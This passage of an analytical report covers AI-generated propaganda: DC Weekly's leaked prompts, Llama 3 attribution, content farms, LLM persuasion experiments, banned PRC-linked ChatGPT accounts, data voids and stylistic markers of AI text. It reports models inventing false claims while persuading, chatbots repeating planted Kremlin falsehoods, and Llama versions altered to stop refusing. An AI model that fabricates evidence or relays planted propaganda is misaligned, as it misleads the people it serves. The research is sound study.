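| Instruction | What they measured | Newspaper articles | Propaganda articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not mention other media | Share of sentences that contain a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military | Subjectivity score, from counts of vague evaluative words | 0.48 | 0.54 |
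| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military | Objectivity score, from counts of names, dates and figures against opinion words | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Extract the article and make it different | Articles that share more than half their sentences with another | 2.5% | 10% |

The propaganda articles were also more negative, and by one measure they grew more negative towards the end. One article criticised Macron's government for neglecting thefts of expensive bicycles.

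The differences fit the instructions, but they would also fit human propaganda. Researchers found adequate sources in 35% of an earlier set of 100 pro-Russian articles, compared with 80% of mainstream articles. An honest columnist may also quote nobody and be thoroughly negative about Macron. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections differ in purpose and publisher as well as authorship, so the measurements can't isolate the effect of AI.

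Long identical passages suggest that someone published the same rewritten text more than once. An instruction to make an article different should reduce copying, and a model that rewrites the same source twice will usually vary the wording. The repetition is therefore good evidence of shared production across supposedly independent sites, but poor evidence of AI, since DC Weekly copied most heavily before it adopted a model.

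### Testing which model wrote the articles

Icard and colleagues then tested Recorded Future's claim about Llama 3 with Raidar, a method based on the idea that a language model asked to improve a text makes fewer changes if a model wrote it, because the wording already resembles what the model would produce. The researchers need only the text and candidate models to try on it.

They measured the changes by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The similarity score is

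1 − lev(*t*₁, *t*₂)/max(|*t*₁|, |*t*₂|),

where *t*₁ is the original, *t*₂ is the rewritten version and |*t*| is the length of a text. If an article has 1,500 characters, the new version has 1,200 and the change takes 600 edits, the score is 1 − 600/1,500 = 0.6. Identical texts score 1.

Seven models each rewrote every article in both collections, using seven different instructions such as "Polish this text in French." Three were the Llama 3 versions Recorded Future had named, two of them altered to stop them refusing requests. The other four were not under suspicion. If a Llama 3 model had written the propaganda, the three Llama versions should have changed it less than they changed the newspaper articles.

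They did, but so did Mistral and Zephyr, a model built on Mistral, and the gap was largest for Mistral. Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. Icard and colleagues conclude that the results support the involvement of Llama 3 and suggest that Mistral models may also have been involved. They acknowledge that Llama and Mistral may share traits that the method can't distinguish.

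The second explanation seems more likely, or at least the results give little reason to prefer the first. The test compares propaganda with professional journalism, and models may change the two by different amounts for reasons unrelated to who wrote them, such as how many quotations they contain. A more demanding test would have each candidate rewrite the same source articles, then check whether the method could identify which one wrote each version. Without that test, the result is consistent with Recorded Future's attribution but adds only a little support for it.

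The method also couldn't support an accusation against a particular article, because the collection a text came from explained only about 2% of the variation in texts' average scores. A difference that small can be highly statistically significant across 5,000 articles but nearly useless for judging one. The procedure took an average of 95 hours per model on a powerful graphics card.

### Direct traces and mere style

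A leaked instruction is much stronger evidence of AI use than a general resemblance to AI writing, because it is a trace of how the text was produced. Honest writers also use the words and punctuation common in AI writing, but hardly anyone writing without a model would end a news report by explaining that it follows an instruction to be cynical.

Leaked chatbot text doesn't by itself prove deception. A charity worker might ask a chatbot to shorten a newsletter and accidentally leave in a sentence saying that the new version keeps a friendly tone. That would show carelessness and the use of AI, but no intent to deceive. DC Weekly's leaks are incriminating because the instructions were to hide the source and slant the news, and because the site's journalists didn't exist. The note naming GPT-3 is good evidence that the operators used a language model, but weaker evidence of which one, because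 models sometimes misidentify themselves.

Leaks are also rare, so they help investigators more than readers. Linvill and Warren estimated that fewer than 1% of DC Weekly's AI stories contained one. If the rate were 1%, someone who read 20 articles would have an 18% chance of seeing a leak, while an investigator who downloaded 1,000 could expect about ten. A careful operator can also search for phrases like "as per the given instructions" and delete them before publication. The absence of leaks therefore doesn't show that people wrote a site's articles.

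### Content farms and "slopaganda"

Most of these sites seem to exist to earn advertising money. A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap articles to attract visitors, and automated systems place advertisements beside them without regard to quality. In spring 2023 the ratings company NewsGuard found 49 farms that ran mostly or entirely on AI. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. They therefore first found the farms that had carelessly left such phrases in their articles.

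*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, had listed 3,006 sites in 16 languages by March 2026. To be listed, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI text without clearly saying so and look as if people write it. It must also show strong evidence that nobody properly oversees the content, such as chatbot error messages in many articles. A newspaper that openly uses AI and edits the results doesn't qualify.

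NewsGuard (2026) put the growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. The average over the previous year was evidently lower, since even 300 a month would have added 3,600 sites, more than the whole list. Farms may be multiplying faster, but NewsGuard had also just begun using detection software from Pangram Labs, with analysts reviewing the results. Both companies sell these services. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports on a search that identified more than 15,000 in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for all languages. Any count depends on how much AI text, and how little supervision, qualifies a site for inclusion.

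NewsGuard linked 358 of its 3,006 sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516. The commercial farms also spread falsehoods, whether or not their owners care about politics. In October 2025, one called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of Bad Bunny as the half-time performer. Coca-Cola did not sponsor the Super Bowl. The article carried advertisements for companies including AT&T and Expedia. Propagandists can also reuse such stories. When a farm called CitizenWatchReport claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, Russian state media repeated the claim.

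Some owners buy established news sites, which come with a reputation and years of history that a new site lacks. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI text, plagiarism and fake writers. The brothers claimed 50 million page views a month. The company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, within two weeks of the investigation, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026).

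Writers now often call unwanted AI-generated material "slop". *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) combines the word with "propaganda" to name unwanted AI content, true or false, that someone spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends. By this definition, a content farm that publishes false celebrity news for advertising money produces slop but not slopaganda.

Klincewicz and colleagues argue that slopaganda exceeds older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, scope and speed, and that its makers can tailor it to individual readers. The effects seen at news sites are more modest. DC Weekly's output rose 2.4 times, and every visitor saw the same pages. The difference from older propaganda is greater if the comparison is with the KGB, which planted its story about HIV in a real Indian newspaper that it had created years earlier to spread Soviet propaganda. Sadek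 and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the research company Graphika, also find that AI has made influence campaigns faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated.

The term describes DC Weekly's routine articles well, since a model slanted them for political ends. It is much less apt for the Cartier story, which depended on a woman in St Petersburg performing for a camera and on news sites in Africa willing to publish her claim.

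## How far covert AI propaganda reaches and persuades

DC Weekly's rewritten articles persuaded survey respondents about as well as the copied ones had, but respondents read them only because researchers showed them the articles. Propaganda of this kind raises four separate questions: whether the text can persuade someone who reads it, whether anyone reads it, whether repeating it helps, and whether readers then behave differently. Experiments have answered the first question fairly well, but laboratory work can reveal little about the second, which matters at least as much.

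### Persuading people who are paid to read

The earliest good evidence comes from a study of GPT-3, a model that is now very old. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six articles that journalists or researchers had exposed as covert propaganda, probably from Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, and had it write three versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and rated the main claims of all six. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

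| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| A GPT-3 article, as generated | 43.5% |
| A GPT-3 article, leaving out the two of 18 that missed the point | 45.6% |
| A GPT-3 article from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from the better instructions | 52.7% |

The last row makes the model look better than it is. The researchers chose the best article on each topic by its score in this same survey, so some of the winners probably scored highest partly by luck, and a propagandist who had to choose before publication would do less well. The original propaganda was also a modest standard to match, since only 38.7% of respondents found it trustworthy. A rise of 19 points from one article is less alarming than it looks, because respondents answered soon after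 reading, on subjects such as Syrian medical supplies that few of them can have had firm views about.

Later experiments used more familiar political questions and let the model reply to participants' arguments. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 shifted ratings by about 7 points on average, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 10.5.

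The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, and each extra checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, much less than one would expect from warnings about personalised "slopaganda". The extra claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

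Operators who avoid monitored services can get much of this effect too. Hackenburg and colleagues added a second program to a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop. The program, trained on earlier conversations, picked the most promising of 12 possible replies. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o.

Other researchers, including Salvi and colleagues in a 2025 study of GPT-4, had found signs that a chatbot could persuade as well as an ordinary person, or better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much more skilled persuaders. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a program. The shifts below are relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

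| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the advantage disappeared.

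That result matters for covert propaganda, though the experiment was not designed to study it. A fake persona posing as a retired teacher from Ohio would not be believable for long if it replied instantly with 300 words of statistics. To stay in character, the model would have to give up such replies, which made it more persuasive than the experts. Participants did rate the slower version as more human. That version would be only about as persuasive as a champion debater, but an operator could run thousands of copies. Readers would also have trouble detecting its falsehoods, because participants' sense that their partner had lied bore almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

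Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the later study, the AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. A single conversation in the spring would therefore have very little effect on an autumn election, although nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

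All these participants were also paid for their attention. The median conversation in the contest with experts lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

### Signatures and donations

People who change their answer on a questionnaire may not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether talking with an AI led people to sign eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

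Instructing the model to argue from information about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective approach for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques that included appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step. Effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated across versions of the test, but this finding is uncertain because the larger comparison had only 15 conditions and its results are also consistent with a correlation of about 0.5 in either direction.

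The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but they produced signatures mostly among people who already did. If this holds outside the laboratory, an operation trying to get people to act would do better to target those who already agree with it but haven't acted, and measuring changes in opinion would miss most of its success.

Signing a petition takes only a minute, however. In the contest with experts, talking with AI also increased the amount people gave to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus, by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. Neither experiment measured votes.

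### One message in many wordings

Most covert accounts post messages rather than hold long conversations. Their operators often have many accounts post the same thing, hoping that repetition will make a claim feel true and widely held. Platforms can easily find identical posts, and readers may notice them too, but a language model can reword the message for each account.

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, compared repeating a message in identical words with paraphrasing it using AI. They collected posts that had circulated in many near-identical copies in two American campaigns, one claiming that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election and the other that an elite had planned the pandemic, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. The paraphrases kept nearly the same meaning but had a 44% more varied vocabulary. In 2024 the researchers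 showed 1,200 Americans sets of ten posts, seven of which repeated the message, either in identical words or in paraphrase. A control group saw other posts.

Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the exact claim, a related one or the campaign's general story. For the exact claim, the data rule out an average effect of the paraphrases much above 0.3 on a six-point scale. The paraphrases slightly raised people's estimates of how much of the public agreed with the campaign (by 1.7), while the rise for the copies (1.2) was not significant. The difference between the two was well within chance (p = 0.49), so these results don't show that paraphrasing works better than copying.

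The results for sharing were similar. Identical posts made people less willing to share one than the control group was, while paraphrased posts did not, but the difference between identical and paraphrased posts was not statistically significant. After reading paraphrases, Republicans' belief in the exact claim rose more than Democrats', but this result came from an unplanned analysis and was barely significant (p = 0.046). The paper also contradicts itself on whether repetition made Republicans feel more or less that someone was trying to persuade them, so that result is best ignored.

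Dash and colleagues think their figures are a lower bound, because real campaigns repeat themselves over weeks rather than in one sitting, and they may be right. The claims tested were also famous ones on which most people had made up their minds by 2024, and a new rumour might behave differently. On present evidence, though, paraphrasing mainly helps an operation stay online by getting its posts past filters for duplicates, which is useful only if people see those posts.

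### Two campaigns that found almost no audience

Two covert propaganda operations exposed in June 2026 show how badly such efforts can go. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, both probably in China.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators were probably a social media team at a private technology company that worked for Chinese provincial governments. They wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments, in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, arguing that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They once asked for a comic strip based on a real regional newspaper's report about a grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what power suppliers are paid for being available at peak demand. Accounts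 on X that were probably fake posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. Their hashtags included #capacityauction, a topic few people follow, and #datacentersuccess, which didn't fit a campaign against data centres.

The same operators also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk publicly about America's failings. This was the cleverer idea, since it would have reached people through someone real whom they already followed.

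Their internal reports, which ChatGPT helped to write, were more ambitious than the posts. One described how to build believable Facebook personas with everyday lives, test different topics, buy advertisements and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed some. The operators also asked for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The operators wanted the cartoons to show President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. Other requests, such as those about protests and police incidents in China, suggested a link to the public security system, but OpenAI could not identify the operators' institution.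 The operators also requested bulk comments attacking Israel and repeating antisemitic claims, as well as material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan.

OpenAI linked the accounts that posted this material to others on X whose supposed owners complained that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data and damaged their lives. OpenAI says the complaints were false. It inferred the link because the accounts reposted one another, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The complaints did not appear to have been written by OpenAI's models, so the company could not have found them by searching its users' records.

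Hardly anyone responded to either campaign. OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and found no sign that the story about leaked data had left X or that prominent real accounts had spread it. It also found no evidence that Data Center Bandwagon had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

OpenAI has a stake in this because it needs data centres and the second campaign attacked it by name. That might tempt it to exaggerate the foreign role in local opposition, so its finding that the posts drew little attention is more believable. OpenAI argues that the campaigns still matter because they reveal which themes Chinese operators are testing. This is reasonable, but it concerns the operators' intentions rather than their effect on Americans.

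### Does low engagement mean little effect?

Sceptics can make a strong case from results like these. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* starts from the point that a message's total effect depends on both how many people see it and how much it moves each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Using a language model to double the persuasive power of a post that 200 people see would help a propaganda operation far less than showing the original post to 20,000.

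On this view, AI has improved the factor that matters less. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument despite their own striking results. They add that settled opinions and short attention have always limited mass persuasion, and that AI does not obviously remove either limit. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who has studied online propaganda for many years, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question. Officials' warnings often concern only what operators can produce and deliver. For example, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, spoke of unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

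The main reply is that investigators see a biased sample. Suppose 10 of 100 operations are skilled, and investigators catch one of those and 45 of the 90 clumsy ones. Skilled operations would then be only about 2% of known cases, though they are 10% of the total. Some evidence supports this. Public knowledge of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, comes from leaked internal documents. DiResta's own opening example is of Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, a use that can't be measured in likes or reposts.

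Still, the bias can't hide everything, because wide reach attracts fact-checkers and reporters, as it did with the Cartier story and with Dark Clark. A very successful operation is therefore in some ways easier to notice than a failed one. A false story that millions of people are repeating can't stay hidden, although its operators may. The networks run by AI agents in 2026 are a partial test, because their operators used downloaded models that no AI company could monitor. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) nevertheless describes those campaigns as crude.

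A different reply is that propaganda can work without persuading its readers. In the Clemson research that Jackson and Hendrix present, Linvill and Warren tracked 11 invented stories about President Zelensky's extravagance, which Storm-1516 spread over about a year and a half. The stories contained words that people rarely used alongside his name, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", so the researchers could measure what share of X posts mentioning Zelensky also contained the relevant word before and after each story appeared. The share was almost zero beforehand and averaged about 8% in the week after a story's release.

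That is a large part of the conversation about a wartime leader. Linvill argues that it can matter even if no reader changes their mind, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. Meduza reports that JD Vance, the American vice president, even repeated one of Storm-1516's stories. Operations that place articles in real outlets, as Bogus Bylines did, rely more on the outlets' audiences than on their own.

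The 8% includes posts calling the Cartier receipt a forgery as well as posts from people who believe it, because both use the same two words. The 11 stories were well documented, which probably means they did better than the many others the network has released. The figure also covers planted stories regardless of the tools that produced them, and these stories relied heavily on staged videos and paid influencers. It is therefore evidence that narrative laundering can change a conversation, but only indirect evidence about generated text.

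The sceptics seem right about the typical AI-assisted account network, whose posts reach almost no one. Their argument is weaker for operations that reach the existing audience of a newspaper, an influencer or a politician. AI helps those operations produce supporting material, but access to that audience matters more.

### Stories planted for chatbots

Propaganda may also gain credibility when a chatbot repeats it. When someone asks about a recent event, the chatbot may search the web and summarize the pages it finds. These usually include reports from reputable outlets, if any have covered the event. If none have, the only pages available may be ones that a propagandist wrote for the purpose. Researchers call such a gap a data void. A propagandist can exploit it even if no person reads the pages, as long as the chatbot's search finds them. This was apparently the plan behind the Hanover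 Institute.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates news sites for disinformation risk, examines how often chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin claims. It reports on questions put to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large about contested subjects that mainstream media had barely covered. Of 128 answers from each model, 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that support its line, often without a rebuttal.

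These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects with little reliable coverage. If 1% of the questions people really ask fell into such a gap, the same failure rate would affect about 0.7% of answers. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that models "occasionally" link directly to material from foreign operations. An answer that repeats a claim may also name its source, which lets readers check it, but many won't. According to GDI, 60% of searches end without a click on any result.

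A small share of answers could still matter if the subject is a little-known candidate or a new rumour. While newspapers check a story, the false version may be the only one a chatbot can find.

### The 2026 midterms

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online, falsely accusing James Talarico, the state's Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the former intelligence official Jessica Brandt links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. She argues that this made the claims more credible than any social media post could.

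People may well trust a search engine's summary more than a stranger's video, but the episode doesn't show how many Texans saw either. Brandt's article came out on 2 November, the day before the election, so it could not have measured any effect on the result. To measure one, researchers would need the companies' records of who asked the chatbots about Talarico and what answers they got. They would also need to know whether those people would otherwise have voted differently, which nobody knows.

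Outsiders are also losing access to data. Warren and Linvill could count posts containing a given word but no longer had the cheap access to full messages that Twitter used to offer researchers. Jackson notes that the US government may have dismantled much of its own capacity to monitor foreign operations. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that the evidence did not support claims made in October 2026 that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian internet company Yandex had silenced Russia's bots. DiResta also found that shrinking access to data had made such claims harder to check.

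## The stylistic markers of generated text and where they come from

Readers most often mention the stylistic markers below. The examples are invented.

| Marker | Example |
|---|---|
| Favoured words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" | "This newsletter delves into the intricate history of our car park." |
| The em dash, or long dash | "The bakery closed in May—nobody knows why." |
| Contrast with a rejected alternative | "This is not just a timetable. It is a promise to commuters." |
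| Groups of three | "The new library is bright, modern and welcoming." |
| Sentences of even length | "The hall needs a new roof. The club has raised the money. The work will start in June." |
| A tidy summary at the end | "Ultimately, a good allotment takes patience as much as soil." |

People used all of these patterns long before computers did. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony begins his funeral speech with "Friends, Romans, countrymen" and says he has come "to bury Caesar, not to praise him", which is a group of three and a contrast in two lines. The evidence that models overuse certain words and dashes is much stronger than the evidence that they overuse tidy endings, because software can easily count words and dashes in millions of texts.

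### Counting words in biomedical abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, wanted to estimate how many scientists write with AI without guessing which models and prompts they use. They borrowed the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to predict each word's share in 2024 if ChatGPT had never come out.

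If *p* is the actual share and *q* the expected one, the excess is either a gap or a ratio:

δ = *p* − *q*  and  *r* = *p*/*q*.

The gap between the actual and expected share of abstracts containing a word is more useful for common words, and the ratio of the two shares is more useful for rare ones. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, while the share containing "delves" was 28 times the expected share.

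World events also change vocabulary, so the researchers sorted the excess words by hand into content words and style words. In 2021 nearly all were content words related to COVID, such as "respiratory". Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, mostly verbs. A new disease or laboratory technique would not lead thousands of scientists to start writing "showcasing" at the same time.

The gap gives a minimum for AI use. If 5.2% of abstracts contain "potential" only because a model put it there, then at least 5.2% of abstracts went through a model. To raise this minimum, the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. Ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave a minimum of 13.4%, and a separate group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. They published the average, 13.5%, as their minimum for 2024.

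The true figure was probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for AI-assisted texts that would have contained the words anyway. Let *h* be the share of unassisted texts that contain a word, *m* the share of AI-assisted texts that do, and β the share of all texts that are AI-assisted. The share that researchers observe is then

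*s* = (1 − β)*h* + β*m*,  so  β = (*s* − *h*)/(*m* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (*s* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the old trend. The gap is 17 percentage points, and the formula gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If the researchers choose a group of words so large that almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the real figure. On this basis, they estimate that 31% of abstracts were AI-assisted in 2024, and 68% in December 2025.

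Neither method works on a single abstract. Going by the figures for "these", 33 of every 50 abstracts with the word would have contained it without AI. "Delves" is much stronger evidence, because the old trend accounts for only about one in 28 of the abstracts that used it in 2024. But the word is so rare that a reader who relied on it would miss nearly all AI-assisted abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted 14 uses per million words that year, or about one in every 350 abstracts of 200 words. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish authors who used a model from authors who had picked up its vocabulary.

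### Why models write this way

Copying the training text doesn't seem enough to explain why ChatGPT overuses certain words. Juzek and Ward tested this explanation on 21 overused words, including "delves" and "intricate", that had also surged in scientific abstracts for no obvious reason. The words were far rarer in older abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's output. Companies keep their exact training text secret, but it very likely includes a lot of this kind of writing.

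Explanations for the frequent em dashes in generated text also tend to start with the training text. In Drucker (2026), *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal suggests that developers give more weight to great authors and journalists, who use a lot of dashes. The programmer Sean Goedecke has pointed to digitised nineteenth-century books. *The Last Fingerprint* instead attributes them to markdown, a plain-text formatting system that uses dashes to mark lists and divisions.

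None of these theories explains why models trained on broadly similar text differ so much. In essays on everyday topics generated for *The Last Fingerprint*, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2. The differences must come largely from what each company did after pre-training. An untuned Llama model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the paper argues from this that the habit is already latent after pre-training. But that rate is about a sixth of the human average, so it is poor evidence that training text makes models overuse dashes.

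For favoured words, the evidence points more clearly to human raters. In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward had an untuned and a tuned version of Llama continue the same scientific abstracts. The tuned version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the untuned one. Earlier researchers had listed 32 words as AI favourites, and the tuned version used 28 of them more often than the untuned one did. The people who rated abstracts for Juzek and Ward also showed a slight preference for such words. Together, these results make a good case that ratings cause at least part of the overuse, but they aren't conclusive because tuning also involved other kinds of training.

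Raters may already be turning against the best-known words. In the 2025 experiment, people chose the abstract with more AI-favoured words only 46.6% of the time if it contained "nuanced". In an earlier test, 201 people in India tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. If companies' own raters feel the same way, the process that probably made these words common will now make them rarer.

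The cause of the contrast habit is less certain. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied the phrase "rather than" and found that raters in public preference data favoured answers containing it, and that publicly available reward models scored those answers higher. Telling a model to be honest also made it use the phrase more. They suspect raters like the phrase because raters judge one answer at a time. A single "rather than" can look careful, and the raters' scores would not have reflected how tiresome the phrase becomes with repetition. One GPT-6 model used it about 12 times in each research paper it wrote.

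But their most direct test does not support this explanation. They had an open model called Tülu 3 write papers at three stages of its training, and it used "rather than" no more often after learning from preferences than before. They found heavy use of the phrase only in commercial models. Preference training may still be responsible there, but nobody outside those companies can check because the preference data is secret.

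### How quickly the markers change

A user can remove some markers just by asking. *The Last Fingerprint* gives these rates of em dashes per thousand words under three sets of instructions:

| Model | Asked only for an essay | Also told to avoid headings, lists and bold | Also told not to use em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
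| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

These figures come from ten short essays per model, so the small differences mean little. The large ones matter to anyone who relies on em dashes to identify generated text. Claude almost stopped using them when told to write plain prose, even when the instructions didn't mention dashes. GPT-5.4 hardly used them even without that instruction, which casts doubt on Ocal's view that models' default behaviour has barely changed. The human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so at least one person used dashes more often than any of the models.

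If CopyCop's altered versions of Llama 3 punctuate like the Llama models in the test, the network's articles would contain few or no em dashes. A reader who relies on em dashes to spot generated text could miss those articles, and might accuse a human columnist who likes em dashes of using AI.

New markers also replace old ones. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of papers published in 2019, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per thousand words, slightly less than the human authors' 0.11. Two later OpenAI models used it 1.6 and 2.0 times. Someone who learned to recognise AI writing from GPT-4o in 2024 would not have considered the phrase a marker. When the newest of these models revised its papers in response to criticism, it used "rather than" a little less but the form "X, not Y" about 40% more. A company that trains a model to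 avoid one phrase may therefore find the same habit in another phrase.

Writers adapt too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Geng and Trotta's finding that several marker words became much less common after people identified them in early 2024 as typical of AI. The use of "significant" kept rising, probably because the word is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. Lists of markers therefore tend to be least useful for detecting AI text from people who have read the lists.

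### When people pick up the models' words

Authors can paste a model's words into a paper without adopting them, so researchers have studied unscripted speech to find out whether people use those words themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. For each word that ChatGPT uses especially often, they predicted how often people would have said it without ChatGPT, using a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT came out.

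On science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its predicted frequency between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then fell to 15% below it. The fall began around the time the word became notorious and OpenAI made a newer model free. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed above their predicted frequencies. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

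Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but less certain pattern in 22 million words of podcast transcripts. Fourteen of 20 AI-associated words became more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no overall change. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it appeared only a few dozen times in each period, so the increase could be chance. "Crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise, since languages change anyway. Juzek and Ward had found that nearly all of the 21 words they studied were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

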